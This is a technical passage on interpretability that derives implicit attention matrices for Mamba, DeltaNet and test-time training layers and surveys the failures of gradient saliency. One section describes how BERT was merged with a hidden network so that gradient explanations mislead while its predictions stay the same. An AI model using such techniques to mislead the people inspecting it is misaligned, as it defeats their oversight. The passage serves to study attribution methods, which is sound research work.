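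The weights in Mamba's attention matrices can be negative, and the rows don't sum to 1. Mamba also has about three orders of magnitude more of these matrices than a transformer, according to Ali and colleagues. Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 384 channels per layer, compared with three heads in DeiT-Tiny, and each channel's matrix is itself a sum over $N$ state entries. To get one matrix per layer, Ali and colleagues average over channels, so positive and negative entries can cancel. The analyst therefore still has to choose how to combine the exact matrices, and a similar choice causes cancellation in the gradient map.

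In Mamba-2, all features in a head share the same $\tilde\alpha_{ij}$, which makes the comparison with attention closer. In one of Ren and colleagues' two-directional heads, without any convolution or gate inside it, the map is $|\tilde\alpha_{ij}|$ times a constant for tokens before $i$, and the backward recurrence's implicit weight times a different constant for tokens after $i$. This assumes that the parameters are fixed and the input is taken after normalisation. The constants differ because separate parts of a learned matrix apply to the two directions. A map that is brighter to the left of the diagonal may therefore reflect that matrix rather than a longer memory in the forward direction.

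### The full derivative of a selective recurrence

In a selective layer, token $j$ also sets $a_j$ and $b_j$. For a single number of state and $j<i$, the full derivative is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=c_i\,(a_{j+1}\cdots a_i)\,\big[\,b_j+b_j'\,x_j+a_j'\,h_{j-1}\,\big],$$

where a prime marks a derivative with respect to $x_j$. The term $b_j$ alone would give the implicit attention. The term $b_j'x_j$ appears because the token affects how strongly the layer writes it, and $a_j'h_{j-1}$ appears because it affects how much of the existing memory survives. When $j=i$, the derivative also includes $c_i'h_i$, since the current token sets the read strength.

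The bracket does not depend on $i$, so when the state is a single number, the full gradient and the implicit attention differ only by a separate factor for each column. The influence of token $j$ therefore fades over later outputs in the same way in both tables, but the input that matters most to a given output can differ between them. When a channel has several state entries, each entry has its own decay and its own bracket, so the fading can differ too.

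Because of the last term, $a_j'h_{j-1}$, a token that only erases memory can have a large gradient if the memory holds a large value and a small change in the token would alter how much of it survives.

Horbatko proves that the full derivative of a Mamba block is at most a constant times $\exp(-\lambda\sum\Delta_k)$, where $\lambda$ is a lower limit on the decay rates and the sum runs over the tokens after $j$ up to $i$. The implicit attention has a bound of the same form. If the step sizes stay well above zero for a long stretch, distant tokens score close to zero on both measures. The proof leaves out layer normalisation and assumes that each step's parameters depend only on the current token, which isn't true if a convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence.

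### A three-token example

A recurrence with one number of state is enough to show how far the measures can diverge. Let

$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t,\qquad g_t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x_t}},\qquad h_0=0.$$

This is a special case of a Mamba recurrence that Horbatko analyses, with a decay constant of −1 and a step size of $\ln(1+e^{x_t})$. A large input opens the gate $g_t$, which writes the new token and erases the old state.

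For the inputs 2, 0 and −1, the gates are 0.881, 0.5 and 0.269. The state becomes 1.762, then 0.881, then 0.375. The measures for the final state are:

| Token | Input | Implicit weight | Absolute gradient | Contribution | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.322 | 0.399 | 0.644 | 0.797 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.044 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.101 | −0.269 | 0.101 |

Each token's contribution is its implicit weight times its input, and the three contributions add up to 0.375, the actual state. Gradient × input adds up to 0.898. It also gives the third token a positive score, although that token lowered the state.

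Token 2 has the largest implicit weight but the smallest gradient. Raising $x_2$ slightly writes more of the token, which adds 0.5 per unit to the second state. It also opens the gate further, which erases more of token 1 and subtracts 0.440 per unit. The third step keeps 73.1% of the 0.060 difference, so the gradient is 0.044.

This is correct for small changes but misleading for large ones. Raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 increases the final state by about 0.80, while the gradient predicts an increase of 0.09 and the implicit weight predicts 0.73. Lowering $x_2$ from 0 to −2 also increases the final state, by 0.32, because the gate closes and preserves more of token 1. For this change, the gradient predicts a decrease of 0.09 and the implicit weight predicts a decrease of 0.73. The gradient is small because $x_2=0$ is close to a local minimum of the final state.

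Token 2's contribution is zero, but its presence halves the memory of token 1. Leaving token 2 out altogether would raise the final state from 0.375 to 1.019.

The gradient can also be larger for the erasing token. If the first input is 10 instead of 2, token 1 contributes 3.66 to the final state and token 2 still contributes nothing. But token 2 now has an absolute gradient of 1.46, about four times token 1's 0.37. This high score correctly reflects that token 2 strongly affects how much of token 1 remains, but it does not mean that token 2 supplied the stored value.

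### Adding the other parts of a Mamba layer

A Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, an activation function and an output gate. Ali and colleagues' matrix covers only the recurrence. Zimerman and colleagues combine all four parts into one matrix for each channel:

$$H=W'\,\hat\alpha\,Z\,M.$$

From right to left, $M$ applies the convolution, which mixes each token with a few tokens before it. Next, $Z$ applies the SiLU activation, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid (a value between 0 and 1). The diagonal of $Z$ holds the computed sigmoid values as constants. Then $\hat\alpha$ is the implicit attention of the recurrence, and $W'$ holds the computed gate values on its diagonal.

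The convolution changes how weight is divided among tokens. Suppose it takes 0.6 of the current token and 0.4 of the previous one, and the recurrence gives position 5 a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the activation, token 5 gets 0.3 of that weight and token 4 gets 0.2. The recurrence alone would assign all 0.5 to token 5. In Zimerman and colleagues' tests, the larger matrix also gave better explanations than the recurrence alone.

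The same method works for several related layers. For Mamba-2, the method adds a diagonal matrix containing the computed scale factors of the layer's extra normalisation. For Griffin, a model whose recurrence resembles Mamba's, the matrix again combines a gate, a recurrence and a convolution. RWKV, another recurrent design, divides exponential weights by their total, so its implicit weights look more like those of ordinary attention.

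These matrices are not fully exact, because Zimerman and colleagues ignore bias terms and, for RWKV, leave out a step that mixes each value with the previous token's. They also omit linear layers that mix features within a token, because those layers don't move information between tokens.

The matrix also depends on a convention for assigning credit when computed numbers are multiplied. Suppose an output is the product of two such numbers, $p$ and $q$, both equal to 3. Treating $p$ as a fixed weight credits all 9 units of output to $q$, and treating $q$ as fixed credits all 9 to $p$. Either choice gives a matrix that reproduces the output. Zimerman and colleagues treat the gates as weights, which fits the usual view that a gate controls how much content passes through, but the algebra doesn't require it. Gradient × input avoids the choice by crediting 9 units to each factor, but the credits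 then add up to 18, twice the output.

### Gated DeltaNet

For Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen's hybrids, unrolling gives a single number per pair of tokens, just as in an attention head. Let $P_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})$, the matrix that multiplies the old state at step $t$. Then

$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\beta_j\,q_i^{\top}P_iP_{i-1}\cdots P_{j+1}k_j.$$

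Without the matrices $P_t$, the weight would be a plain comparison of query and key. Each $P_t$ shrinks the stored content and removes part of what was written under the key of token $t$. For example, if tokens 3 and 4 have the same key of length 1 and $\beta_4=1$, then $P_4k_3=0$, so token 3 gets a weight of zero in output 4 and every later output. These zeros are in column 3 of the matrix. Column 4 shows only what token 4 wrote, so the implicit matrix again does not attribute the erasure to token 4.

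These weights connect value vectors to the outputs of the recurrence. Any convolution or gate around the recurrence needs the same treatment as in Mamba.

### Test-time training as linear attention

Some recent layers, called test-time training layers, use a small neural network as their state. For each token, the layer takes a gradient descent step that trains the network to output the token's value when given its key, then applies the updated network to the query. Because the network changes with every token, it seems hard to describe the layer with an attention matrix.

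Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, show that many of these layers nevertheless compute a weighted sum. Their theorem requires the network's last layer to be linear, with no bias. The gradient for a linear layer's weights is the product of the vector that entered the layer and the error at its output, so each training step adds one such product to the weights. After token $t$, the output is

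$$o_t=\phi_{t+1}(q_t)\Big(W_0+\sum_{i\le t}\phi_i(k_i)^{\top}\hat v_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the part of the network before its last layer, as it stands at step $i$, and $W_0$ is the last layer's initial weights. The effective value $\hat v_i$ is minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's output. The dot product $\phi_{t+1}(q_t)\cdot\phi_i(k_i)$ acts as the attention weight on $\hat v_i$. This is linear attention, which omits the softmax that makes ordinary attention weights positive and sum to 1. Momentum in the training steps changes only the size of the effective values.

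The formula doesn't always separate a token's effect from those of earlier tokens. With a squared-error loss, $\hat v_i$ is proportional to the difference between the token's value and the network's current prediction, which depends on all earlier tokens. Attributing $\hat v_i$ to token $i$ would therefore include some of their effects. Liu and colleagues note that a single linear layer with this loss is equivalent to DeltaNet, for which the products of $P_t$ above separate the tokens properly. With a dot-product loss, $\hat v_i$ is proportional to the token's own value, so the problem doesn't arise.

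If training also updates the earlier parts of the network, $\phi_i$ depends on the tokens before $i$. The weights are still exact for that input, but changing one token can change the weights on many others. Some designs also rescale the last layer's weights after each step. Liu and colleagues point out that this rescaling prevents the simple sum over tokens, although an analyst could hold the computed scale factors fixed and unroll the layer again.

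A more serious gap is that Liu and colleagues' formula for LaCT, one of the two designs they study in detail, is not exact as written. LaCT orthogonalises each accumulated gradient, which roughly means making the matrix stretch all directions equally, before adding it to the weights. The formula instead orthogonalises each token's term separately, which can give a different result. In one dimension, orthogonalising a number keeps only its sign. Orthogonalising the sum of 3 and −1 therefore gives 1, but orthogonalising each number first and then adding gives $1-1=0$.

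They also trained simplified versions, which indicate how an exact matrix would affect performance. For a 760-million-parameter language model, updating only the last layer lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 16.43 to 15.93. Removing every extra component, which leaves plain linear attention, raised it to 16.80. Simplifying an image classifier in a similar way raised its accuracy from 79.34% to 79.54%. At these sizes, a developer can have an exact matrix with little or no loss in performance.

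A negative weight in such a matrix doesn't by itself mean that a token counts against something, because the sign has meaning only together with the value. Liu and colleagues retrained models with gradient ascent, which pushes the network away from the correct values, and these models performed about as well as the originals. Ascent reverses the sign of the effective values, and the rest of the model can learn to compensate.

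### The LSTM

An LSTM has no comparable matrix. Let $m_t=(c_t,h_t)$ be the cell and output together. The derivative of output $i$ with respect to an earlier token is a product of step Jacobians:

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j}=E\,J_i\,J_{i-1}\cdots J_{j+1}\,\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial x_j},\qquad J_t=\frac{\partial m_t}{\partial m_{t-1}},$$

where $E$ selects the output and discards the cell. A small change in the cell at one step follows from the product rule:

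$$dc_t=f_t\odot dc_{t-1}+c_{t-1}\odot df_t+g_t\odot di_t+i_t\odot dg_t.$$

With only the first term, the product would reduce to $f_{j+1}\odot\cdots\odot f_i$, and the forget gates would play the role of Mamba's decays. The other terms arise because the gates and the candidate depend on the previous output $h_{t-1}$. Token 3 can therefore change how strongly the layer writes token 4 and how much it forgets at token 5. In a single selective state-space recurrence, each step's parameters depend only on the current token, so such effects have to pass through other layers.

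The LSTM remains nonlinear even with its gates held fixed, because it still applies a tanh to the candidate and another to the cell. The cell is still an exact weighted sum of past candidates, with weights $f_{j+1}\odot\cdots\odot f_i\odot i_j$. But each candidate already mixes the current token with the previous output, so these weights apply to computation steps rather than individual tokens.

An analyst could go further and replace $\tanh(z)$ with $z$ times the computed ratio $\tanh(z)/z$. That would reproduce the output, with a remainder for the bias terms, much as the treatment of SiLU does in Mamba. However, SiLU is defined as a product, whereas the analyst would introduce this ratio only to make the algebra linear. Zimerman and colleagues apply their method to gated linear recurrences and don't extend it to the LSTM.

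The output's tanh also affects the size of the scores. Its slope is $1-\tanh^2(c)$, which is about 0.01 when the cell state $c$ is 3. A cell that has stored a strong signal can therefore pass on almost no gradient, so the map mainly reflects the features whose cells are closer to zero.

### When an exact matrix makes the gradient unnecessary

Where an implicit matrix exists, it is usually better than the gradient map for finding which tokens supplied the content of an output. Its weights times the values add up to the output, apart from biases and any starting state, and an analyst can compute it from quantities the layer already produces. For a Mamba-2 head with 197 tokens, the implicit matrix requires 19,503 weights in each direction and no backward passes, while the gradient map requires 197 backward passes.

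The implicit matrix isn't enough to determine whether an output would respond to a small change in a token. It leaves out the token's effects on decays, gates and write strengths, which reversed the ranking in the three-token example. An attention matrix has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how changing a token would change the attention weights. Only the full derivative includes all of these effects, and only for small changes.

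A comparison between architectures should hold the same things fixed in each one. Ren and colleagues compare DeiT's attention scores, which correspond to a fixed-weight derivative, with full derivatives from their Mamba and LSTM layers. They could have used implicit attention for Mamba, but they had no such option for the LSTM, so a consistent comparison of all three would need full derivatives from DeiT as well.

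Using two different measures may affect the finding that the architectures' patterns grow more alike with depth. In attention, weights and full gradients tend to differ most in rows that spread their weight over many different tokens, as rows in the shallow layers tend to do. Some of the variation between architectures in those layers could therefore come from the difference in measures.

In a selective recurrence, an analyst can also calculate both derivatives. Most software can block backpropagation through chosen quantities, so the analyst can get the fixed-weight gradient from a second set of passes with the decays, write strengths and read strengths blocked. Subtracting it from the full gradient, before taking absolute values, isolates the token's effect on the memory and the gates. For token 2 in the example, the full gradient is 0.044 and the fixed-weight gradient is 0.366, so the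 remaining effect is −0.322. These two sizeable effects nearly cancel, so someone who saw only the full gradient could wrongly conclude that the token hardly matters.

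## Known failures of gradient saliency, and which of them apply here

Most criticism of gradient saliency concerns heat maps that explain a classifier's final output. A gradient interaction map uses the same kind of derivative, but only of a head's output with respect to the same layer's input. Some known failures depend on the final classification step, so they mostly don't affect the map. Others come from the derivative itself and affect the map fully, and long recurrences cause an additional problem.

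### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the current input. If the function has levelled off there, the gradient is zero, even if the output changed a lot before that point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$, the gradient and gradient × input are both zero, although the output is 1 there and would be 0 at $x=0$. They argue that a feature should get a non-zero score if changing it alone from a reference value, the baseline, changes the output.

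Their remedy, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and adds up the gradients along it:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the score is $2\times 0.5=1$. The scores of all features add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. But the scores depend on the baseline, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. With a baseline of 1, the score in the example would be zero again.

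Recent work on language models mostly favours integrated gradients over plain gradients. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attribution to choose which tokens to act on when steering a model, and found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores attention heads and feed-forward layers rather than tokens. On four arithmetic tasks, gradient × input scored 0.14 and integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, where higher is better. On four tests of subject–verb agreement, the two methods' scores were within 0.04 of each other. Saturation is one possible cause of the gap in arithmetic, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

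Saturation also affects a gradient map inside one layer, but in attention this is not a reason to use the attention matrix instead. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 6. The lower-scoring token gets a weight of 0.0025, and its entry in the gradient map is also tiny, because the whole off-diagonal gradient is multiplied by the attention weight. Raising that token's score by 6 would increase its weight to 0.5, but neither the matrix nor the map shows this. A reader who accepts this limitation in attention weights should therefore accept it in the map as well.

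Integrated gradients are awkward to apply inside a layer. They need a baseline, and while a black image is a natural one for a photograph, the input to layer 7 has no obvious neutral value. A vector of zeros is the simplest choice, but it works badly because layer normalisation cancels changes in length. Along the path from zero to the actual vector, the mixer's input changes only in a tiny stretch near zero, which ordinary integration steps would miss. An analyst should apply the method to the normalised vectors instead, perhaps with their average over many images as the baseline. The method also takes a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues report 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation, which would turn the 591 backward passes for a DeiT-Tiny layer into 11,820 to 177,300.

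### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

In deep networks the gradient can also change erratically between almost identical inputs, a problem called shattering. The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$ illustrates this. It stays within 0.01 of the line $y=x$, but its gradient is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Although the gradient at any one point is correct, it is almost useless for predicting how much $f$ changes when $x$ changes by 0.1.

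SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients. In this example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is enough to average out the swings and give a gradient of 1. The method also helps with saturation, but only if the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. For Sundararajan and colleagues' function at $x=2$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives an average gradient of 0.16, while noise of 0.2 gives practically zero.

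The averaging has to come before the absolute values are taken. If the analyst takes absolute values first, the swings no longer cancel, and the average in the wavy example is about 6.4. Ren and colleagues average finished maps over a batch, so their averaging does not act as SmoothGrad. Any gradient noise in their layers would remain as background brightness across the whole map.

It is an open question how noisy the map of a single layer is. The map leaves out the feed-forward networks and all the other layers, so it covers a much shallower computation than a whole network. But an LSTM applies its nonlinear update 197 times in each direction to one DeiT-sized input, so it is itself a deep computation. A Mamba recurrence is linear in its state, which removes one source of erratic gradients, but another remains because its gates depend on the tokens. An analyst can measure the noise by slightly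 perturbing the layer's input at random and recomputing the map. If the ranking of tokens within a row of the map changes, a single map isn't reliable enough to read.

### Randomisation checks

A saliency map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the maps from some popular methods closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which involves no model. They proposed two checks. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorised them, with more than 95% training accuracy, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that depends on what the model learned should give different maps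 in both comparisons.

Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients at certain units to get cleaner pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of task may have produced this result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained network should highlight it, and a random one may well do the same. Similar maps therefore don't prove that the method ignores the model. They built tasks in which the right answer differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, they pasted two photographs side by side, and only one of them determined the label. Random networks and networks that were only pretrained highlighted both photographs, but the network trained on the task highlighted the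 relevant one, with both Guided Backprop and plain gradients. They concluded that the check may be too weak to choose between methods. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) accepts their argument and adds that no such test can validate a method for every task.

A gradient interaction map depends on the layer's weights by construction, so passing the weight-randomization check would mean little. The check is more useful for showing which patterns come from training and which come from the architecture. Untrained attention has scores near zero, so in DeiT-Tiny every token gets a weight of about 1/197. In an untrained LSTM whose forget gates are near 0.5, the direct path through the cell loses half its strength at each step and about 99.9% over ten steps. The DeiT-Tiny table would therefore be almost uniform before training, while the LSTM table would already show a narrow bright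 diagonal.

Ren and colleagues found that maps of shallow layers vary between architectures, but they report no randomisation check. A simple check would replace only the token mixer's weights with random ones, keep the layer's input the same, and recompute the map. If the two maps are similar, the trained mixer's map may still be correct, as Yona and Greenfeld's argument implies, but it isn't evidence of anything the layer learned.

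### Gradients that change while predictions stay the same

A classifier turns its raw class scores, the logits, into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between the logits. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 12 and 11. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observed that adding the same function of the image to every logit therefore changes no predictions. If that function is 100 times the brightness of a corner pixel, the gradient of every logit will highlight that corner. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, a standard image classifier. In the altered network, heat maps based on the logits highlight the upper left corner whatever the image shows, while those based on probabilities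 don't change.

Starting from probabilities or log-probabilities avoids the problem but is not always better. In tests on image models, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient methods located the relevant region better when they explained logits.

Nothing in the training objective fixes the gradients of ordinary classifiers, so it remains odd that they look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like. When they trained networks to improve that implicit model, the gradients became more structured. If they are right, a tidy heat map may reflect what the network has learned about images in general and have little to do with how it decides between classes. A tidy interaction map is equally weak evidence of how a model reaches its output.

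The freedom to add a function without changing the output mostly disappears inside a layer. Ren and colleagues' map starts from the features of a head, and adding a function to those features normally changes what the rest of the network receives. There is a narrow exception if every later part of the network normalises its input first, because a layer can then raise all the features of a token equally without any effect. A head could contain a large signal that its final projection turns into such a shift, and the map would include that signal. Measuring the Jacobian block after the final projection, with the mean over output features removed, excludes the signal.

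Manipulation is also possible without this loophole. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a trained BERT text classifier with a second network that had almost no influence on the predictions but very large gradients on words of their choice. The merged model's predictions matched the original's in 99% of cases for sentiment and 98% for logical inference between sentences. Gradient × input ranked the first word highest in 8.3% of sentences with the original sentiment model and 99.5% with the merged one. SmoothGrad was almost as vulnerable, at 98.3%, while the rate for integrated gradients rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original network to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word highest in 47.8% of sentences.

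Their construction adds the second network's attention heads alongside the original ones and keeps the two sets of features separate, so the interaction maps of the original heads would not change. The misleading gradients would appear only in the added heads. An analyst looking at one head at a time might notice that some heads have little effect on later layers, but an average over heads would mix the added heads with the original ones.

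Researchers who train their own models have little reason to worry about deliberate manipulation, but ordinary training could produce a similar effect. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) trained small four-layer transformers to sort and reverse sequences, and reports that gradient attribution can systematically overlook components responsible for generalisation. Its result concerns components rather than tokens, and the models are tiny. Still, the gradient of one head can't show how much the rest of the network uses that head, so a bright interaction map may belong to a head that hardly matters.

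### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for any reasonably flexible class of models, an attribution method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at telling how the output would respond if a feature changed near its current value. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the method scores each feature as if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on game theory, are both complete and linear.

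Integrated gradients can give a feature the same score in two functions that respond in opposite directions to a small change in that feature. Let $f(x)=x/2$, and let $g$ rise linearly from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then fall linearly to 1 at $x=2$. Both functions go from 0 to 1 between the baseline of 0 and the input of 2, so integrated gradients gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising $x$ slightly above 2 would increase $f$ and, if the decline continues, decrease $g$. The plain gradients at $x=2$ are 0.5 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, and their signs match these changes.

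The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient interaction map because the map is not complete. The map measures the effect of very small changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues consider the plain gradient the more reliable tool for that purpose. They also exempt linear models, which include a recurrence or an attention head with its mixing weights held fixed. The theorem mainly affects someone who uses integrated gradients to avoid saturation and then treats the scores as predictions about nearby changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. This is feasible for a single layer because each run is short.

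*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models that rank the same features differently. Neighbouring image patches are strongly correlated, so two Mamba replacements trained from different random starting points could rely on different patches in the same region of sky. Their maps could then disagree even if each is accurate for its own model. The difference between a Mamba map and an LSTM map therefore needs to be compared with the difference between maps from two Mamba models.

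### Vanishing gradients in recurrent layers

The gradient from an output to a distant token passes through every step in between. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of it remains if each step multiplies it by 0.9, and about 61% if the factor is 0.99. In an LSTM the gradient can also grow, because the gates and candidates feed back through learned weights. A factor of 1.1 per step multiplies the gradient by about 117 over 50 steps. The decays in a Mamba layer never exceed 1, so they can shrink the gradient but not amplify it.

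Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, traced the fading of earlier inputs in saliency maps mainly to the forget gate, assuming small recurrent weights. They then trained LSTMs on synthetic series of random noise with 100 time steps and 100 features. In each series, they added 1 to a block of features for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Because they knew exactly which entries mattered, they could measure how well the saliency map overlapped with them on a scale from 0 to 1.

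| Position of the signal | LSTM accuracy | Saliency overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 |

The overlap is zero for both earlier positions, but the accuracies suggest different explanations. With the early signal, the LSTM did barely better than guessing, so it probably never learned to carry the information to the end, and an empty map would be correct. With the middle signal, it classified almost every series correctly, so it must have used the signal, and the map failed to show it.

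The overlap measure compares the raw size of the gradients with the size of the inputs, so a map could rank every entry correctly and still score near zero if all its gradients were small. Even the late signal scored only 0.019. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) repeated the experiments with measures based on precision and recall, and an ordinary LSTM still detected informative features better when they occurred later. The bias towards recent inputs therefore doesn't seem to come only from the measure.

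The remedies in both papers change the model, so they don't help an analyst who needs to understand an existing one. Ismail and colleagues let each LSTM step attend directly to earlier inputs, which raised the overlap to between 0.10 and 0.12 and the accuracy to 100% in all three positions. The later paper changes the training procedure so that the LSTM's saliency no longer favours late steps.

### Telling forgetting from local flatness

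A small entry for a distant token can mean that the layer has forgotten it, or that the output happens to be flat around the token's current value. For a selective state-space layer, the recurrence gives an exact way to tell. Suppose the analyst changes token $j$ by any amount and leaves the others alone. In a recurrence with one number of state, later decays depend only on later tokens, so for $i>j$

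$$\tilde y_i-y_i=c_i\,(a_{j+1}\cdots a_i)\,(\tilde h_j-h_j),$$

where a tilde marks the values after the change. If the product of decays is close to zero, no moderate change to the state at step $j$ can reach output $i$, and the layer really has forgotten the token. If the product is well above zero but the gradient is small, either the state is locally flat around that token or the output is hardly reading the memory at that moment. The size of $c_i$ settles which.

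In the gated recurrence from the three-token example, a memory of 2 and a current token of −6 leave the gate almost closed, at 0.0025, and give a new state of 1.98. The state's gradient with respect to the token is −0.017, which predicts that raising the token from −6 to 0 would lower the state by 0.10. The actual drop is 0.98, because the gate opens halfway and erases half the memory.

Ten more tokens follow. If each step keeps 95% of the state, 60% of that change survives and the final state differs by 0.59, although the gradient's magnitude is only 0.010. If each step keeps 50%, the final state differs by 0.001. Both cases look black on a map whose bright entries are near 1, but the products of the decay factors, 0.60 and 0.001, distinguish them.

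If the state has several entries, the analyst needs one product for each, and a token counts as forgotten only if all the products are close to zero. A short convolution before the recurrence spreads a token over the next few steps, so each product should start after those steps. In Ren and colleagues' bidirectional heads, the forward and backward recurrences have separate products.

This shortcut doesn't work for an LSTM, because a change in one token can alter all the later gates. The product of forget gates still indicates how much of the cell survives along the direct path. Starting the backward pass from the cell $c_i$ instead of the output $h_i$ removes one common cause of flatness, the final tanh. If a token's entry becomes much larger after this switch, the layer had retained information about that token.

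The most general test is to replace the token's vector with the vector at the same position in another image, rerun the layer and measure how far each output moves. With 20 replacements for each of 197 tokens, this takes 3,940 short forward calculations per layer, which can run in large batches. If the gradient is small and no replacement moves output $i$ noticeably, forgetting is the likely explanation. If several replacements do move it, the cause is local flatness.

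### What absolute values lose

Suppose the sum of an output's features has a derivative of 0.5 with respect to one feature of token A and one feature of token B. Raising both features by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.1. If the derivative for token B's feature is −0.5 instead, the two changes cancel. The map gives both tokens a score of 0.5 in either case, so it can't show whether the tokens reinforce or oppose each other.

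Taking absolute values can also hide an attribution's sign, the part that depends most on training. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones, the signs of gradient × input and integrated gradients became unrelated to the originals almost immediately. The rankings by absolute value remained similar, and the outline of the bird in their example image was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers.

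There are also good reasons to drop the sign. In the 2024 backdoor benchmark, gradient methods for images consistently needed absolute values to perform well. Inside a layer, the next projection can flip the sign of any feature, so the signs of Ren and colleagues' derivatives would not show which tokens support a decision.

Multiplying a token's Jacobian block by its normalised vector gives the direction in which the token pushes the head's output. Two tokens reinforce each other if their directions have a positive dot product and oppose each other if it is negative. With attention weights held fixed, the direction is $A_{ij}v_j$, apart from biases. Rotating the head's features doesn't change the dot product. One forward calculation per input token gives its direction for every output, so a DeiT-Tiny layer needs 197 calculations.

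This is a vector form of gradient × input, so its values depend on which input counts as zero. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that make identical predictions, one for digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for the same digits shifted to between −1 and 0. Gradient × input differs between the two networks, but the plain gradient does not. An interaction map would also be the same for both. Signed attributions need a stated reference point, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) traces the meaning of their sign and size to completeness, which is defined relative to a baseline.

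### What averaging over a batch hides

Averaging over images can also hide how selective a layer is. Suppose an output token depends only on token A for one image, so its row in the map is $(1,0)$, and only on token B for another, so its row is $(0,1)$. The average is $(0.5,0.5)$. A layer that mixes both tokens equally in every image would have the same average, even though it isn't selective at all.

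Averaging over images affects how to interpret the finding that token mixing becomes sparser with depth. It can make selective rows look dense, but the reverse can happen only when a few images with large gradients dominate. The concentrated patterns in the deeper layers are therefore probably real, and they must fall on similar positions in many images. The dense patterns in the shallow layers could come from broad mixing, or from narrow mixing whose positions change with the content of each image.

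Images with large gradients also get more weight in the average. If the rows for two images are $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the average is $(5,0.5)$, which makes token A look ten times as important as token B. Dividing each row by its total before averaging corrects this, but the result, $(0.5,0.5)$, still doesn't show that each image depends on only one token. To measure sparsity, an analyst should therefore calculate it for each image and average the results. One common measure, the exponential of a row's entropy, gives the effective number of tokens in the row. It is 1 for each image and 2 for the normalized average.

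## Gradients and attention compared inside the same transformer

Researchers can compute a transformer's attention matrix and gradients for the same input and see how well they agree. Pascual and colleagues made the comparison closest to Ren and colleagues' map, scoring individual heads in BERT, a text model that Google released in 2018. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, and each token can attend to tokens on both sides.

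### Agreement within one layer

Pascual and colleagues ran BERT on 1,800 examples from a logical-inference dataset. They computed each head's gradient scores for the vectors entering the layer, correlated each row of scores with the matching row of attention weights, and averaged the correlations for each head.

Pearson's correlation was above 0.7 in all but two of the 144 heads, and above 0.85 in 90% of them. It can be high just because both rows share one very large entry. For example, the rows (0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) and (0.90, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05) have a Pearson correlation above 0.99, although they rank the last three tokens in opposite orders. Spearman's correlation, which compares only ranks, is 0.2 for these rows. In BERT, Spearman's correlation was above 0.95 in 75% of heads and below 0.9 in only four, so the agreement extends to tokens with small weights.

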